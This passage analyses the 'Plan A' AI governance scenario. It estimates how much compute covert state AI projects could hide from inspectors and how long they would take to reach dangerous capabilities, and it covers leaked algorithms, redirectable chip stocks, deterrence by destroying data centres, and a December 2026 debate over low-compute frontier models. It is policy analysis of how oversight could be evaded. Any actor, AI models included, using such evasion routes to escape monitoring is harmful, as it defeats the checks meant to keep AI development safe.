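Both figures fit the same range once they are set against the compute in the scenario, which has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029:

| Quantity | H100e | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
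| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips not located, in Alexander's account | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Compute used for AI research and development | 100 million | 50% |

The shares are slightly too high because the deal comes later in 2029, when the world would have more chips. Alexander's 1.5% is also close to the worst case rather than the expected one.

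These projects are much larger than the 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined state might conceal. Most of the difference comes from the date, since even a quarter of a percent of the world's chips would be a large number by 2029.

Even so, the group expects such a project to be slow. In a comment under Mowshowitz's survey, one of the authors wrote that it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The author gave it around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing, and gave the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading by then.

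One reader was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies would have done in one. An author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it. The square-root rule in Gan's model gives a rough check. Under that rule, a year of research takes five and a half years with a thirtieth of the compute and 14 years with a two-hundredth. The second fraction compares 500,000 H100e with all the compute the world uses for AI research and development. So the claim of a decade or more holds if the right comparison is with the whole industry, but not if it is with one leading laboratory.

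Leaked methods shorten both estimates. If they made the project 4.7 times as efficient from the start, the same rule would give two and a half years and six and a half years. The estimates therefore depend heavily on whether regulators can hold back new algorithms.

### Discoveries that nobody publishes

Published research gives governments a lower bound on what a covert project knows. The project's researchers can read everyone else's work and add their own discoveries, so they could train models more efficiently than any official project. They could also pursue methods that regulators have banned elsewhere.

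The authors reply that sudden improvements that need little compute have historically been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and one author sees no reason why Plan A would make such a discovery more likely. The project would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because the licensed data centres would monitor that kind of use. This argument is reasonable for an average decade, but less reassuring for one in which AI systems do much of the research, especially if the project has a capable model of its own.

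A different critic worried that if an official researcher found an algorithm that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, total transparency would give it to the whole world. This critic would forbid researchers to share such insights and would let the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it secretly. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly because they would cause a delay.

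Plan A does have one advantage over a shutdown, which is that a covert project would have less to gain. A project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of supervised models as good as human experts. If the world had stopped developing AI, the same project might make its methods 10 or 100 times as efficient over a decade and end up far ahead of everyone.

### Chips that a government could redirect

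Because the plan relies on compute, it leads to a large stock of chips that companies are not allowed to use for unrestricted research. Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, governments could turn them to that research very quickly. Redirecting 1% of 200 million H100e would create a project larger than the median estimate for a covert project.

Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would put its newest data centres where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the deal would lose the chips it had hoped to use. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) invited other researchers to work out competing scenarios in the same detail and suggested that one of them might answer Davidson by limiting compute instead of algorithms. Such a plan would leave less compute to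 redirect but give up the feature that keeps official projects far ahead of hidden ones.

The threat works only against data centres whose locations are known. It also requires leaders who are willing to carry it out and able to tell a real violation from a false alarm.

No instrument can determine whether missing compute is an accounting error or whether a strange research result justifies bombing a data centre, so people have to judge. The group's own accounts of how the plan could fail include regulators who approve models based on flawed safety arguments, despite having the evidence in front of them. Publication helps because outside experts can contradict an official who explains the evidence away, and deterrence helps against deliberate cheating, but neither prevents people from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. Officials in Washington argued about the yields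 of Soviet nuclear tests for more than a decade, although seismologists on every side had good recordings of the same explosions.

### The exchange of 5 December 2026

The day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN asked on LessWrong whether Plan A still made sense. As backslashN read the plan, publishing algorithms is safe only while inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous very soon, or might be already. Another participant, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

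However, "Plan A" never assumed that inspectors would find everything. At 40% utilisation, the 500,000 H100e in its story perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days and 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. The 90-day figure matches Nesov's guess for the large model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. A covert project of that size would have enough compute to repeat a 2026 Claude run, whichever estimate of Claude's compute is right. The disclosure matters more for projects much smaller than the one in "Plan A".

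Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the next table shows. The last column covers the case where analysts have overestimated that compute by a factor of four, the size of Nesov's own correction for Opus 4.x.

| Compute needed for the dangerous model | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e | 500,000 H100e, if the true need is four times lower |
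|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 59 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 years | 195 days | 146 days |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 16 years | 5.3 years | 4 years |

If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough, the plan was already in trouble before Anthropic published anything. If 10²⁹ is needed, a fourfold correction cuts the training time from 16 years to four, and 2001zhaozhao's worry is justified. These times assume a single run with fixed methods. They would be longer for a project that had to do the research first and shorter for one that received better published methods.

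Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's progress also poses a problem for Plan A. He credits mainly algorithms, whereas Plan A calls for most progress to come from chips. If Kaplan is right, regulators would have to change the main source of the leading companies' progress as well as slow it down.

One of the authors wrote in July that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins only once AI can do all of a leading AI project's coding, or later. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that point, and the author would prefer an earlier start.
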